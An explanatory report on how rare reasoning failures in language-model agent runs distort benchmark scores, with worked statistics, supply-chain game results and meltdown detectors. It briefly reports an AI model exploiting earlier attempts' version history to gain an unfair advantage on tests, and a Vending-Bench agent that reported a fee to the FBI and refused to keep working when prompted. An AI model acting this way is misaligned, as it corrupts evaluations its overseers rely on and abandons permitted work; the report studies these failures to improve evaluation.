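# One-off reasoning failures in language-model runs and how they distort the evaluation of multi-agent systems

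## What is a one-off reasoning failure, and how do runs become a score?

A one-off reasoning failure is an error in a language model's reasoning that appears in some runs of a fixed setup but not others. Researchers usually evaluate AI systems by running them on a set of tasks and averaging the results, so a rare but very bad run can shift a system's score and ranking. Multi-agent systems, in which several language models work on a task together, are especially vulnerable to these failures because one model can base its reasoning on another's mistake.

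Suppose four language-model agents manage a simulated supply chain, and their score is the total cost of surplus stock and late deliveries. A researcher gives the same team the same task ten times. Nine runs cost $1,000 each. In the tenth, one agent mistakes a brief shortage for a lasting one and orders far too much, the others react to the inflated order, and the run costs $11,000. The average over the ten runs is $2,000, although no single run cost close to that.

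That average is still the right number for budgeting many runs. If one run in ten really does collapse, someone paying for a hundred more should budget about $2,000 for each, even though the next run will probably cost $1,000. The average cost and the cost of a typical run are different *estimands*, the statistical term for quantities in the world that a statistic should estimate.

The figures are invented, but the pattern occurs in practice. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), agents played the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order. The best setup cut average costs by up to 80% relative to teams of students, but agents with good averages occasionally placed orders that made a whole game very expensive.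 In *AhaBench* (2026), where agents trade through a simulated year, one model recovered from early losses in three runs and went bankrupt in two, yet its mean result across the five was a gain of $495.

### Agents, tasks and runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how random the pick is. At 0, the model should always pick the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often. In practice, results vary from run to run even at 0.

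A *language-model agent* is a model together with a *scaffold*, the ordinary software that passes inputs to the model, carries out the tool calls it requests and returns the results. The same model in a different scaffold is therefore a different agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent this way, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and scaffold together as what is being tested.

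A *multi-agent system* is several agents working on one task under rules about who does what and who sends what to whom. Its *design* is the full specification of its models, roles, prompts, tools and communication rules. The word "agent" is used loosely. In the Beer Game, each agent holds a position in the supply chain and makes decisions week after week. Drammeh (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, uses the word for three successive calls to one small model, each with its own prompt. Even this simple arrangement raises the concern in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that each call starts from the previous output and a model typically accepts flawed input without checking it.

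A *task* is a single problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success, and a *run* is one complete execution of a system on one task, from a fresh start. Anthropic calls a run a trial, and others call it a sample or an episode. Without a fresh start, earlier runs can affect the result. On some internal tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

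### Four origins of a bad run

A low score on a single run may come from a one-off reasoning failure, but a systematic failure, an infrastructure fault or a grading error can produce the same score.

In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents work through professional tasks in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. That looks like a one-off failure. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) gives better evidence that a failing model often has the ability it needed. Twelve models attempted 73 tasks based on aircraft emergency procedures, three runs each, and 268 of the 876 model–task pairs (30.6%) contained both successes and failures. When a failed run left out a required step, the same model had carried out that step in one of its other two runs in 44% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

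A systematic failure recurs in nearly every run of the same setup. On the same expense task, a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, sorted 2,286 model–task pairs from a benchmark of tool-use tasks by their outcomes over three runs and found that 12.5% always succeeded, 65.0% always failed and 22.5% were mixed. Lee interprets the always-failing pairs as gaps in capability and the mixed ones as lapses in reliability. Three runs are too few to separate the two clearly. A system that succeeds on 30% of its attempts will fail three times in a row about 34% of the time, so some of the 65% are probably unstable pairs that failed all three runs by chance. Anthropic also cautions that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts, the task itself is usually broken.

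The proportions also depend on the model. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of tasks, against 78–79% for DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. The unit of counting matters too. Long and colleagues report that two models broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. If a case is a single order and violations are independent, a 25% rate makes at least one violation almost certain in a game with 20 orders, because the chance of avoiding any violation is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

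Infrastructure faults come from the test machinery. Drammeh timed a single-agent system and a three-agent system on the same incident-response problem, with 116 runs each. One single-agent run took 4,009 seconds, while the others averaged about 42, and Drammeh suspected that the model software had locked up. No three-agent run stalled, which Drammeh takes as a hint that dividing the work makes a system more tolerant of faults. This is very weak evidence, because a single stall would have to occur in one of the two systems even if both were equally likely to stall.

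Runs that hit a limit are harder to classify, because the cause may be a limit set too low, which is an infrastructure fault, or an agent going round in circles, which is a reasoning failure. Often both contribute. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, gave every task in version 4.0 an eight-hour time limit so that timeouts would add less noise. They noticed that Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit time and output limits, and its leaderboard run used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. In *ARIA* (2026), a system that tests car infotainment software, repeated runs never reached conflicting verdicts, and most of the variation came from runs that exhausted their retries or steps and returned no verdict. Whatever the cause, runs that hit a limit tend to enter the score. In one game of *RevengeBench* (2026), 14 of 75 runs ended early, and the headline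 figures combine the effect of those runs with ordinary variation among the completed ones.

Grading errors are mistakes in scoring work that may itself be good. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic's researchers fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some have tests that fail correct programs, and others have tests that pass incomplete ones. These errors recur on every run. When a language model does the grading, the grade can also change each time the same work is graded. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), regrading identical transcripts three times moved the overall success rate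 by up to 1.9 percentage points.

A single run cannot separate these origins because it yields only one score. Repeating the run shows whether the failure recurs but not what causes it, because a memory limit or a faulty test can make every run fail as consistently as a model's lack of skill can. Someone has to read the transcript, the full record of what the agent did, to find the cause. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. Jarmak also points out that one success does not show whether another run would succeed.

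Single runs also mislead about designs. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that ranks possible diagnoses for 624 patients with rare diseases. Its developers reran the system, each time removing one agent that acts after the ranking is finished and so cannot affect it. The share of patients whose disease was ranked first still changed by as much as 2.4 percentage points, because every rerun called the diagnosing agent again. Taken at face value, the largest change would have meant that the agent that writes up the results was harming the diagnosis.

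### Three levels of combination

Results can be combined three times between the raw model outputs and the published score. The first time is inside the system, where several agents answer the same question and vote, or debate until they agree, and the system returns one answer. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. But voting doesn't correct an error that all three agents take from the same faulty document.

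The second round combines several runs of one task, and the third combines tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out these two steps: repeated attempts estimate the success rate on each task, and the average of those rates gives the score for the set. For success-or-failure tasks the usual score is *pass@1*, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. With N tasks, m runs of each and cᵢ successes on task i, the estimate is

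pass@1 = (1/N) × (c₁/m + c₂/m + … + c_N/m).

In an example from Milletarì and Kundu with unequal weights, three-quarters of an agent's work is a task on which it succeeds 20% of the time, and the rest is a task on which it succeeds 80% of the time. Its overall single-attempt success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is not near its rate on either task.

Lee describes two systems with the same average score, a pass@1 of one-third. One succeeds every time on a third of the tasks and never on the rest; the other succeeds a third of the time on every task. In the first system, all the variation is *between-task variance*, the spread of expected scores across tasks of differing difficulty. In the second, it is all *within-task variance*, the spread of scores when one system repeats one task. A single run per task would not distinguish the systems, because each would solve about a third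 of the set.

Robustness at one level does not guarantee robustness at the others. Long and colleagues had their agents sample several candidate decisions and aggregate them, which should have steadied the orders if random token choice had been the main problem. It did not eliminate the instability, which they trace to weaknesses in how the model makes decisions. A summary across runs can also be stable when the system is not. The median of the ten supply-chain costs is $1,000 whether the tenth run costs $11,000 or $1 million, and the team collapses just as often. Averaging over many tasks hides instability too. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, notes that two runs can have almost the same overall success rate but disagree on many individual tasks. One of the coding agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 34.4%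 over ten runs of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points between runs. Yet at least one of five attempts solved 52.9% of the tasks, and all five solved only 15.5%, so 37.4% of the tasks would have both a success and a failure within five attempts.

### Measuring the spread

The *mean* of the ten supply-chain runs is their sum divided by their number, $20,000/10 = $2,000. The *standard deviation* describes how far single runs lie from the mean. To calculate it, the researcher squares each run's distance from the mean, adds the squares, divides by one less than the number of runs, and takes the square root, which gives √[(9 × 1,000² + 9,000²)/9], or about $3,162. The *standard error* is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, $3,162/√10 = $1,000. It describes how much the mean would shift if the researcher repeated the whole ten-run experiment.

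A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. For ten runs, the standard method takes the mean plus and minus 2.26 standard errors, which gives −$262 to $4,262, even though a cost can't be negative. The method assumes that the means of repeated experiments roughly follow a bell curve, an assumption that fits poorly when one of the ten runs is an enormous outlier.

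### Bounded and open-ended scores

Success or failure is a *bounded* score. Each run counts as 0 or 1, so a collapse can lower the total by no more than one success. In the long run, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the success rate, and it never exceeds 0.5. Partial credit between 0 and 1 has the same limits. Cost, profit and time are *open-ended*, and a typical run doesn't indicate how bad the worst one can be. If the tenth supply-chain run had cost $101,000, the mean would have risen to $11,000, while the success rate would have stayed at nine in ten. The bounded score is steadier because it ignores how bad a failure is, which may be exactly what a buyer cares about.

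It also matters whether a score is unbounded for good runs or for bad ones. A cost cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so failures dominate its mean. In business simulations, very successful runs often dominate instead. *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs a vending machine, has no defined maximum score. Bankruptcy usually ends a losing run early, while a good run can keep earning, so a few very successful runs can largely determine the mean. Epoch AI's page for the successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the headline result as an average over five runs.

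In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), for example, each of 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year five times, starting with ¥100,000. The market responds identically to identical actions, so nearly all the spread in results comes from the agents. GPT-5.5 finished with ¥702,000 on average, but two of its five runs were bankrupt by day 17. If those two ended with almost nothing, the other three must have averaged about ¥1.17 million. The standard deviation is ¥689,000 by the formula above, the standard error is ¥308,000, and the 95% interval runs from below zero to more than ¥1.5 million.

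## Why does the same system fail on one run and succeed on the next?

Two runs of the same system can differ because the model chooses tokens partly at random, because the hardware does not always add numbers in the same order, or because the environment responds differently. The first difference is usually trivial, but an agent rereads its earlier words and actions before each step, so a small early change can lead to a different plan.

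### Random choice of tokens

A language model gives each candidate token a score, z. The software that runs the model divides the scores by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

Suppose only two candidates are plausible and the first scores one point higher. The software picks the first 73% of the time at T = 1 and 99.3% of the time at T = 0.2. Over 100 such choices at T = 0.2, there is still a 49% chance that it picks the second at least once. Most of these changes are harmless because many sentences have several good wordings, but a few change what the agent does next.

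### Variation at temperature 0

Two runs at temperature 0 often differ, even though they should match word for word, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. In the standard 64-bit format, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers also process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware splits up the sums. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

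Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much variation remains on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a real software project and automated tests check the repair. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations on the full set ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, or 11 to 30 tasks.

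Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread of scores. Compared with each model's usual temperature, the standard deviation of the ten scores rose in four of the six combinations and stayed the same in the other two. This is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes agents less steady, since a standard deviation calculated from ten values is itself uncertain by about a quarter. At temperature 0, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 percentage points in three combinations. The largest was 1.8 points, for the model Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold, where scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

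Changing the temperature can also change the average score. In the simpler scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at 0.2 and 0. A researcher who lowers the temperature to get repeatable results may therefore measure a weaker system.

The choice of host may matter too. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents on a 0–100 index that combines automated checks with a language model's grades. GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 over five repeats on the team's own servers, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The same model scored 60.6 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to outside hosts. The paper reports no spread for the second score, but the gap is about seven times the standard deviation of the first.

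### Environments, simulated users and unclear instructions

Researchers can remove the numerical variation as well as the random sampling. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models at temperature 0 with *batch-invariant inference*, which does the arithmetic the same way whatever else the server is processing. Each model attempted every task three times on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. On each task, a deterministic agent in a fixed environment would succeed every time or never, so its average success rate would equal the share of tasks it solved in all three runs. The three models averaged 29.3%, 25.9% and 29.0%, but solved only 16.6%, 18.0% and 20.5% of tasks in all three runs. Giving each agent a fixed plan did not close the gap. If the inference was deterministic, the remaining variation came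 from the environment.

A small change in the environment can make a system fail a task it would otherwise solve. A second experiment changed the desktop in ways that made no difference to the task. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

Some environments vary by design. In *Vending-Bench*, a language model writes the suppliers' emails and the simulation adds random noise to each day's sales. In *AgentLens*, another language model plays the user, so the simulated user also varies from run to run. Even when an environment is restored to an identical state before each run, pages can load and background processes can finish at different times. *SaaS-Bench* restores its business software this way, so its conclusion that the environment cannot explain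 the variation it found is slightly too strong.

Unclear instructions can also make results vary, because an agent may read an ambiguous request one way in the first run and another way in the second, and the grader may accept only one reading. A run that fails because the agent chose a reasonable reading of a vague request is hardly a reasoning failure. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to spell out the success criteria, GPT-5 solved 57.6% of tasks in all three runs, up from 45.4%. Part of that gain came from making the tasks easier, because the average success rate also rose, from 57.6% to 68.1%. The gap between the average success rate and the share of tasks solved in all three runs shrank only from 12.2 to 10.5 points, and for Kimi it grew.

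### How an early difference grows

Bjarnason and colleagues also identified the first token at which two runs of the same task differ. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. Across the models they plotted, the two runs diverged within the first 1% of the run.

In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in the Django web framework. Both runs used temperature 0 and produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. In the first run, the model searched a single file whose location it had assumed. The file was the right one, but the model put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second run, it searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and solved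 the task.

The example suggests that the change of wording caused the failure, but doesn't prove it. Pairs of runs that both succeed also split early, so an early split alone doesn't explain a bad outcome. A stronger test would restart the agent from several points along a failed run and measure how often it succeeds from each.

In a *SaaS-Bench* task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to record a company as a customer in an accounting program. It also entered a contact person's name, so the program created an individual customer instead. The agent attached later transactions to that record. A balance report then showed the expected amount beside both names, and the agent treated the work as finished. The customer record was worth only 1 of the task's 33 points, but the mistake lost the agent 10. Six of the nine models tested failed to create the company record, so this was more a difficulty built into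 the task than a one-off failure. It still shows how one wrong entry can ruin correct work that depends on it.

A long task gives an agent many chances to make an error. If a task has N steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a flawless run is pᴺ. With 12 steps and a 95% success rate on each, it is 0.95¹², or about 54%. An agent with the same ability on every run would therefore succeed and fail about equally often.

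Real agents also have trouble recovering. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) traces about 65% of the coding-agent failures it examined to flawed reasoning, which typically left the agent stuck in a loop. Failed attempts took 3.5 times as many steps as successful ones, although harder problems would also take more steps.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models in 23,392 runs and found that average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. For some models the fall was steeper than pᴺ predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks, which implies about 33% on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2% of those. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors, meaning that an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay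 wrong.

Correlation between errors would by itself have the opposite effect, because if the error rate per step stays the same and the errors cluster in fewer runs, more runs have no errors. It seems more likely that the longer tasks also had harder steps. Length alone is a poor explanation. On a measure that gives partial credit, coding scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks, while document-processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

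### Vending-Bench and the delivery that had not arrived

*Vending-Bench*, which the company Andon Labs published in February 2025, contains some of the best-documented collapses. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and directs a second agent that fills the vending machine. Its score is its cash plus the value of unsold stock. Each model had five runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean, $2,217.93, compared with $844.05 for the one person who tried the task, but it made a profit in only three of its five runs. The two unprofitable runs must have ended between $476, its worst result, and the $500 it started with, so the profitable runs averaged about $3,375. The worst run lost only $24, or 12 daily fees, so most of the gap between it and the profitable runs was profit the agent never made.

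In the shortest Sonnet run, the agent assumed that its goods had arrived on the morning of the date in the confirmation email, but deliveries could come later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine and got errors because the stock wasn't there. Checking the inventory again later would have solved this problem. The agent also thought that a run ended after ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days of unpaid fees. It announced that the business was closing, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When prompted to carry on, it refused, saying "the business is dead".

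The same mistake appeared in other models' runs. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent acted as if goods in transit had arrived, and later typed its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them ran. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up with about half its starting money left. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped working but later noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to fill the machine, and it began selling again. Every agent faced the same delivery schedule, but runs differed in whether the agent made the mistake and whether it recovered. Such a collapse is therefore not purely random, even when it happens in only one or two runs out of five.

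Running out of memory doesn't seem to have caused the failures. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

Vending-Bench 2 makes the simulated year harder. According to Epoch AI, suppliers may act against the agent's interests, deliveries may arrive late or not at all, and customers may demand refunds. The score is now the money balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock no longer counts. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, and according to Epoch AI's undated summary, the top models score a small fraction of that. The five-run average alone gives readers less information about collapses than the original paper, which also listed each model's worst run.

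### Detecting a meltdown

If software could recognise a collapse as it began, it could stop the run or restart it from a good point. Khanal and colleagues tried to do this from the sequence of tools an agent uses. They define a *meltdown* as a change from coherent work, even if mistaken, to incoherent behaviour such as repeating the same calls or inventing results. Their detector looks at the last five tool calls and calculates their *entropy*, a measure of variety:

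H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the calls that went to tool i. The entropy of five calls ranges from 0 bits, when all go to one tool, to 2.32 bits, when each goes to a different tool. The detector reports a meltdown when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and has risen since the previous window. Five calls can exceed that threshold only if they use at least four different tools. Two calls to one tool and one to each of three others give 1.92 bits, while a 2–2–1 split across three tools gives 1.52.

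This design misses much of what the definition covers. An agent stuck on one tool has an entropy of zero, and the detector would have had nothing to measure in the o3-mini run that typed its tool calls as text. The test software separately stopped any run that made the same call with the same inputs three times within six steps, so that rule, rather than the detector, ended some loops.

DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 were two of the best models on the longest tasks, but they also had the highest meltdown rates on those tasks, at 19% and 13%. Most of the weaker models had a rate of zero. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes become uncontrolled. A simpler explanation is that the detector responds to varied actions. An agent that reads a file, searches the web, edits the file and runs a test within five calls could trigger it while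 working normally. To decide between these explanations, we would need to compare how often flagged and unflagged runs of the same tasks fail.

In a later approach, *CURA* (2026) counts how often the agent writes phrases that suggest a change of course, such as "Wait, I've been going in circles", using a list fixed in advance. On 361 computer tasks, these phrases appeared in 59 of 71 failed runs (83%) and 131 of 290 successful ones (45%). Failed runs contained 25.6 of them on average, compared with 3.5 in successful runs. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, so they contained roughly three times as many phrases for the same length of run.

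In a randomly chosen pair of one failed run and one successful run, the failed run has the higher rate of such phrases about 76% of the time. This makes the phrases a useful warning sign but a poor reason to discard a run, since 131 of the 190 runs with at least one such phrase succeeded. The method is also weak at detecting failures that happen quickly and quietly.

### How many failures are one-off?

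On an expense task in *SaaS-Bench*, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 across three runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10 twice and 0.70 once. On a task about a workplace grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68. The developers chose these cases to illustrate variation, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 five times on each combination of 16 coding scenarios and two simulated users, one relaxed and one irritable. Of the 32 combinations, 15 passed the automated checks every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed on some runs and failed on others. The researchers chose a middling model to expose variation, so a stronger model would probably have mixed results on fewer than half of the combinations.

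The five repeats produced 44 failures, 39 of them in the unstable combinations. By the definition used here, all 39 could be one-off failures, because the same setup also succeeded. But only four combinations failed exactly once in five runs. The other 35 failures came from combinations that failed two, three or four times. Most of the instability therefore came from tasks where the chance of success was close to even, rather than from occasional failures in a series of good runs.

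*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) compares how often different kinds of failure recur from run to run. In each exam, an agent reads a story about cause and effect, analyses a table of data and answers questions about it. The agents have no network access and a fixed program grades the answers, which removes two sources of variation. Twelve models took each exam three times. Errors in data analysis were the most likely to recur. Failures of tools or the software running the code were the least common kind and rarely recurred. Reasoning errors, most often a claim that the data could settle a causal question when they could not, fell in between.

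A failure that doesn't recur every time is not necessarily a fluke. Suppose it has the same probability q in every run. Among tasks where it appears at least once in three runs, it appears in all three with probability

q³ / (1 − (1 − q)³).

When a failure happens in 70% of runs (q = 0.70), the chance that it appears in all three runs, given that it appears in at least one, is about 35%. In the other 65% of these cases, at least one run doesn't have it, even though a failure this frequent is closer to a systematic weakness than to an accident. The chance is about 8% at q = 0.40 and about 52% at q = 0.80.

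The exam results also allow a comparison between models. The harder of the two exams had 97 tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, and the published percentages convert into these counts:

| Model | Right in all three runs | Mixed | Wrong in all three runs | Mixed, as a share of tasks with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 84 | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
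| GLM 5.3 | 66 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 26 | 9 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 15 | 26 | 37% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 42 | 24 | 64% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best model, solved 8 tasks on some runs but failed them on others, compared with 42 for the weakest model. But of the tasks each model failed at least once, the share it also solved at least once was about the same, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 64% for the weakest. Progress has made failures rarer but hasn't clearly made the remaining ones more consistent. The comparison is rough because GPT-6 Astra failed only 13 tasks at least once.

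Leban and colleagues then gave three models ten attempts each at a smaller set of 45 tasks. On the right-or-wrong questions, the number of attempts barely affected GPT-6 Astra's results, but GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B became much less likely to succeed on every attempt as the number grew. On the numerical estimates, the best of several attempts had a very small error for all three models, but the worst had an error about ten times as large. A minority of attempts produced most of the large errors.

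## How does one agent's error spread through a multi-agent system?

One agent's error spreads when another agent treats the faulty output as fact. The second agent then makes a decision that fits what it received but not the task, and passes the result on. The error may shrink or grow at each step, depending mainly on whether the next agent can check its input against anything and how strongly it reacts to that input.

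### Four agents and a three-week delay

In the Beer Game, every message between agents is an order quantity, so researchers can measure how an error grows. The retailer orders from the wholesaler, which orders from the distributor, which orders from the factory. Long and colleagues put a language-model agent in charge of each. A case of beer in stock costs a business 0.50 a week, and a case it owes its customer costs 1.00. In the published prompt, an order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. The agents can't communicate in any other way, and only the retailer sees what customers actually buy.

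Suppose everyone normally orders 8 cases of beer a week, and the retailer orders 12 by mistake. The wholesaler ships 12, which leaves its stock 4 cases lower than usual. If it now expects to sell 12 a week, it orders 16 to cover the new demand and replace the missing 4. That order takes three weeks to arrive. If the wholesaler agent overlooks the goods already on their way, it sees low stock again the next week and orders another 16. The distributor reacts to these larger orders in the same way. By the time the beer arrives, the retailer may be back to ordering 8, and the whole chain is paying to store the surplus.

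Long and colleagues played 30 games of 25 weeks with each of three models. In every game, customers bought 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. The last column of the table shows the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
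| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

The paper's text gives the range as 26% to 45%, but Llama's figures work out to 52%. Qwen was clearly the best of the three, since its worst game cost less than the average game of either other model. A model's costs can also be steady but high. In a 20-week version of the game, the older GPT-4o mini had a coefficient of variation of only 13%, but its average cost was more than three times that of GPT-5 mini.

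### Agent bullwhip

Supply-chain researchers use the term *bullwhip effect* for swings in orders that grow from the retailer to the factory within one game. Human players are known to produce this effect, and *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found it in teams of identical language-model agents, although the agents' orders varied much less than those of human players in earlier studies.

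Long and colleagues define *agent bullwhip* as the growth of differences between repeated games. They take the order that one business places in a given week and calculate its variance (the square of the standard deviation) across the 30 games. Two ratios then describe the growth:

Ψ = variance of a supplier's order in week t / variance of its customer's order in week t

Φ = variance of a business's order in week t + 1 / variance of its order in week t

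A Ψ above 1 means differences between games grow along the chain, and a Φ above 1 means they grow over time. If Ψ were 4 at each of the three steps from retailer to factory, the factory's variance would be 4³ = 64 times the retailer's. Its standard deviation would be 8 times as large, so a typical difference of one case at the retailer would become eight cases at the factory.

With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between games. The wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. These differences also grew as the weeks passed, so the agents did not become more consistent as they gained experience.

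Orders can vary because demand varies or because the agents decide differently. The *law of total variance* separates the two. If q is an order and D is the series of customer purchases,

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)].

The first term is the variance of the average order across demand series, and the second is the average variance among games with the same demand. Suppose half the games have low demand and an average order of 4, and the other half have high demand and an average order of 8. The first term is then 4. If orders also have a standard deviation of 3 among games with the same demand, the second term is 9 and the total variance is 13.

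Demand followed the same pattern in all 30 games, so the first term was zero and all of the variation came from the agents' decisions. A second experiment kept customer demand at 4 cases throughout, removing the jump from 4 to 8 that might have set off different reactions in different games. The differences still grew along the chain and over time, so they can arise without an outside shock.

### Why voting did not steady the orders

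Long and colleagues sampled the model 10 or 100 times before each order in the Beer Game and used the most common quantity. This method works well on questions that most samples answer correctly, but orders still varied widely between games, and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median gave similar results.

One explanation is that the models have a weak policy, meaning a poor rule for deciding what to order in a given situation. They overreact to unfilled orders and overlook goods in transit, and sampling them again produces the same poor reasoning.

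This explains the high costs better than it explains the variation between games. A model that made the same mistake every time would place the same bad orders in all 30 games. The games must first differ in some way before a poor policy can magnify the difference.

Voting may also have left more randomness than it seems. If 60% of samples favour one of two quantities, a vote of 100 samples picks that quantity about 98% of the time. Four agents place 100 orders in a 25-week game, so about two of those orders would still go the other way. If only 52% of samples favour one quantity, the vote picks it about 65% of the time.

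An appendix to the paper offers a different explanation, based on a simplified supply chain. Each business forecasts its customer's orders, giving the latest order a weight of λ, and tries to hold enough stock for θ weeks. Its stock target also contains a random error with variance σ². The variance between games in the orders of the k-th business is then at least

2σ²(1 + Γ + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

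With θ = 4 and λ = 0.2, Γ is about 3.3, and the factory's variance is at least 52 times the retailer's. The variance at every level of this model is proportional to σ², so a vote that removed 90% of the randomness from each decision would also remove 90% of the variance at the factory. This weakens Long and colleagues' argument that voting fails because the chain amplifies whatever randomness remains.

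If voting really made little difference, either the votes left most of the randomness in place or real agents overreact to small changes, for instance by ordering far more once they owe a certain number of cases. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the model the same situation many times and measuring how much the voted order varies. The paper plots the orders from its voting runs but doesn't report variances, so it doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

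### Budget limits and further training

Two other measures clearly worked. The first was a budget limiting each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the researchers simulated groups of games and adjusted the model to favour decisions that led to lower costs than the corresponding decisions in other games. They trained a single model on the experience of all four businesses and gave each business a copy. The training games used random demand, not the pattern in the test.

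| Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| With a budget limit | about 1,236 | 12% | about 1,566 |
| After shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The budget limit is simple, but it requires knowing the total demand in advance, which a real company would have to estimate. Neither the budget limit nor reinforcement learning establishes why voting failed, because a budget blocks a huge order whatever its cause, and reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less varied as well as better.

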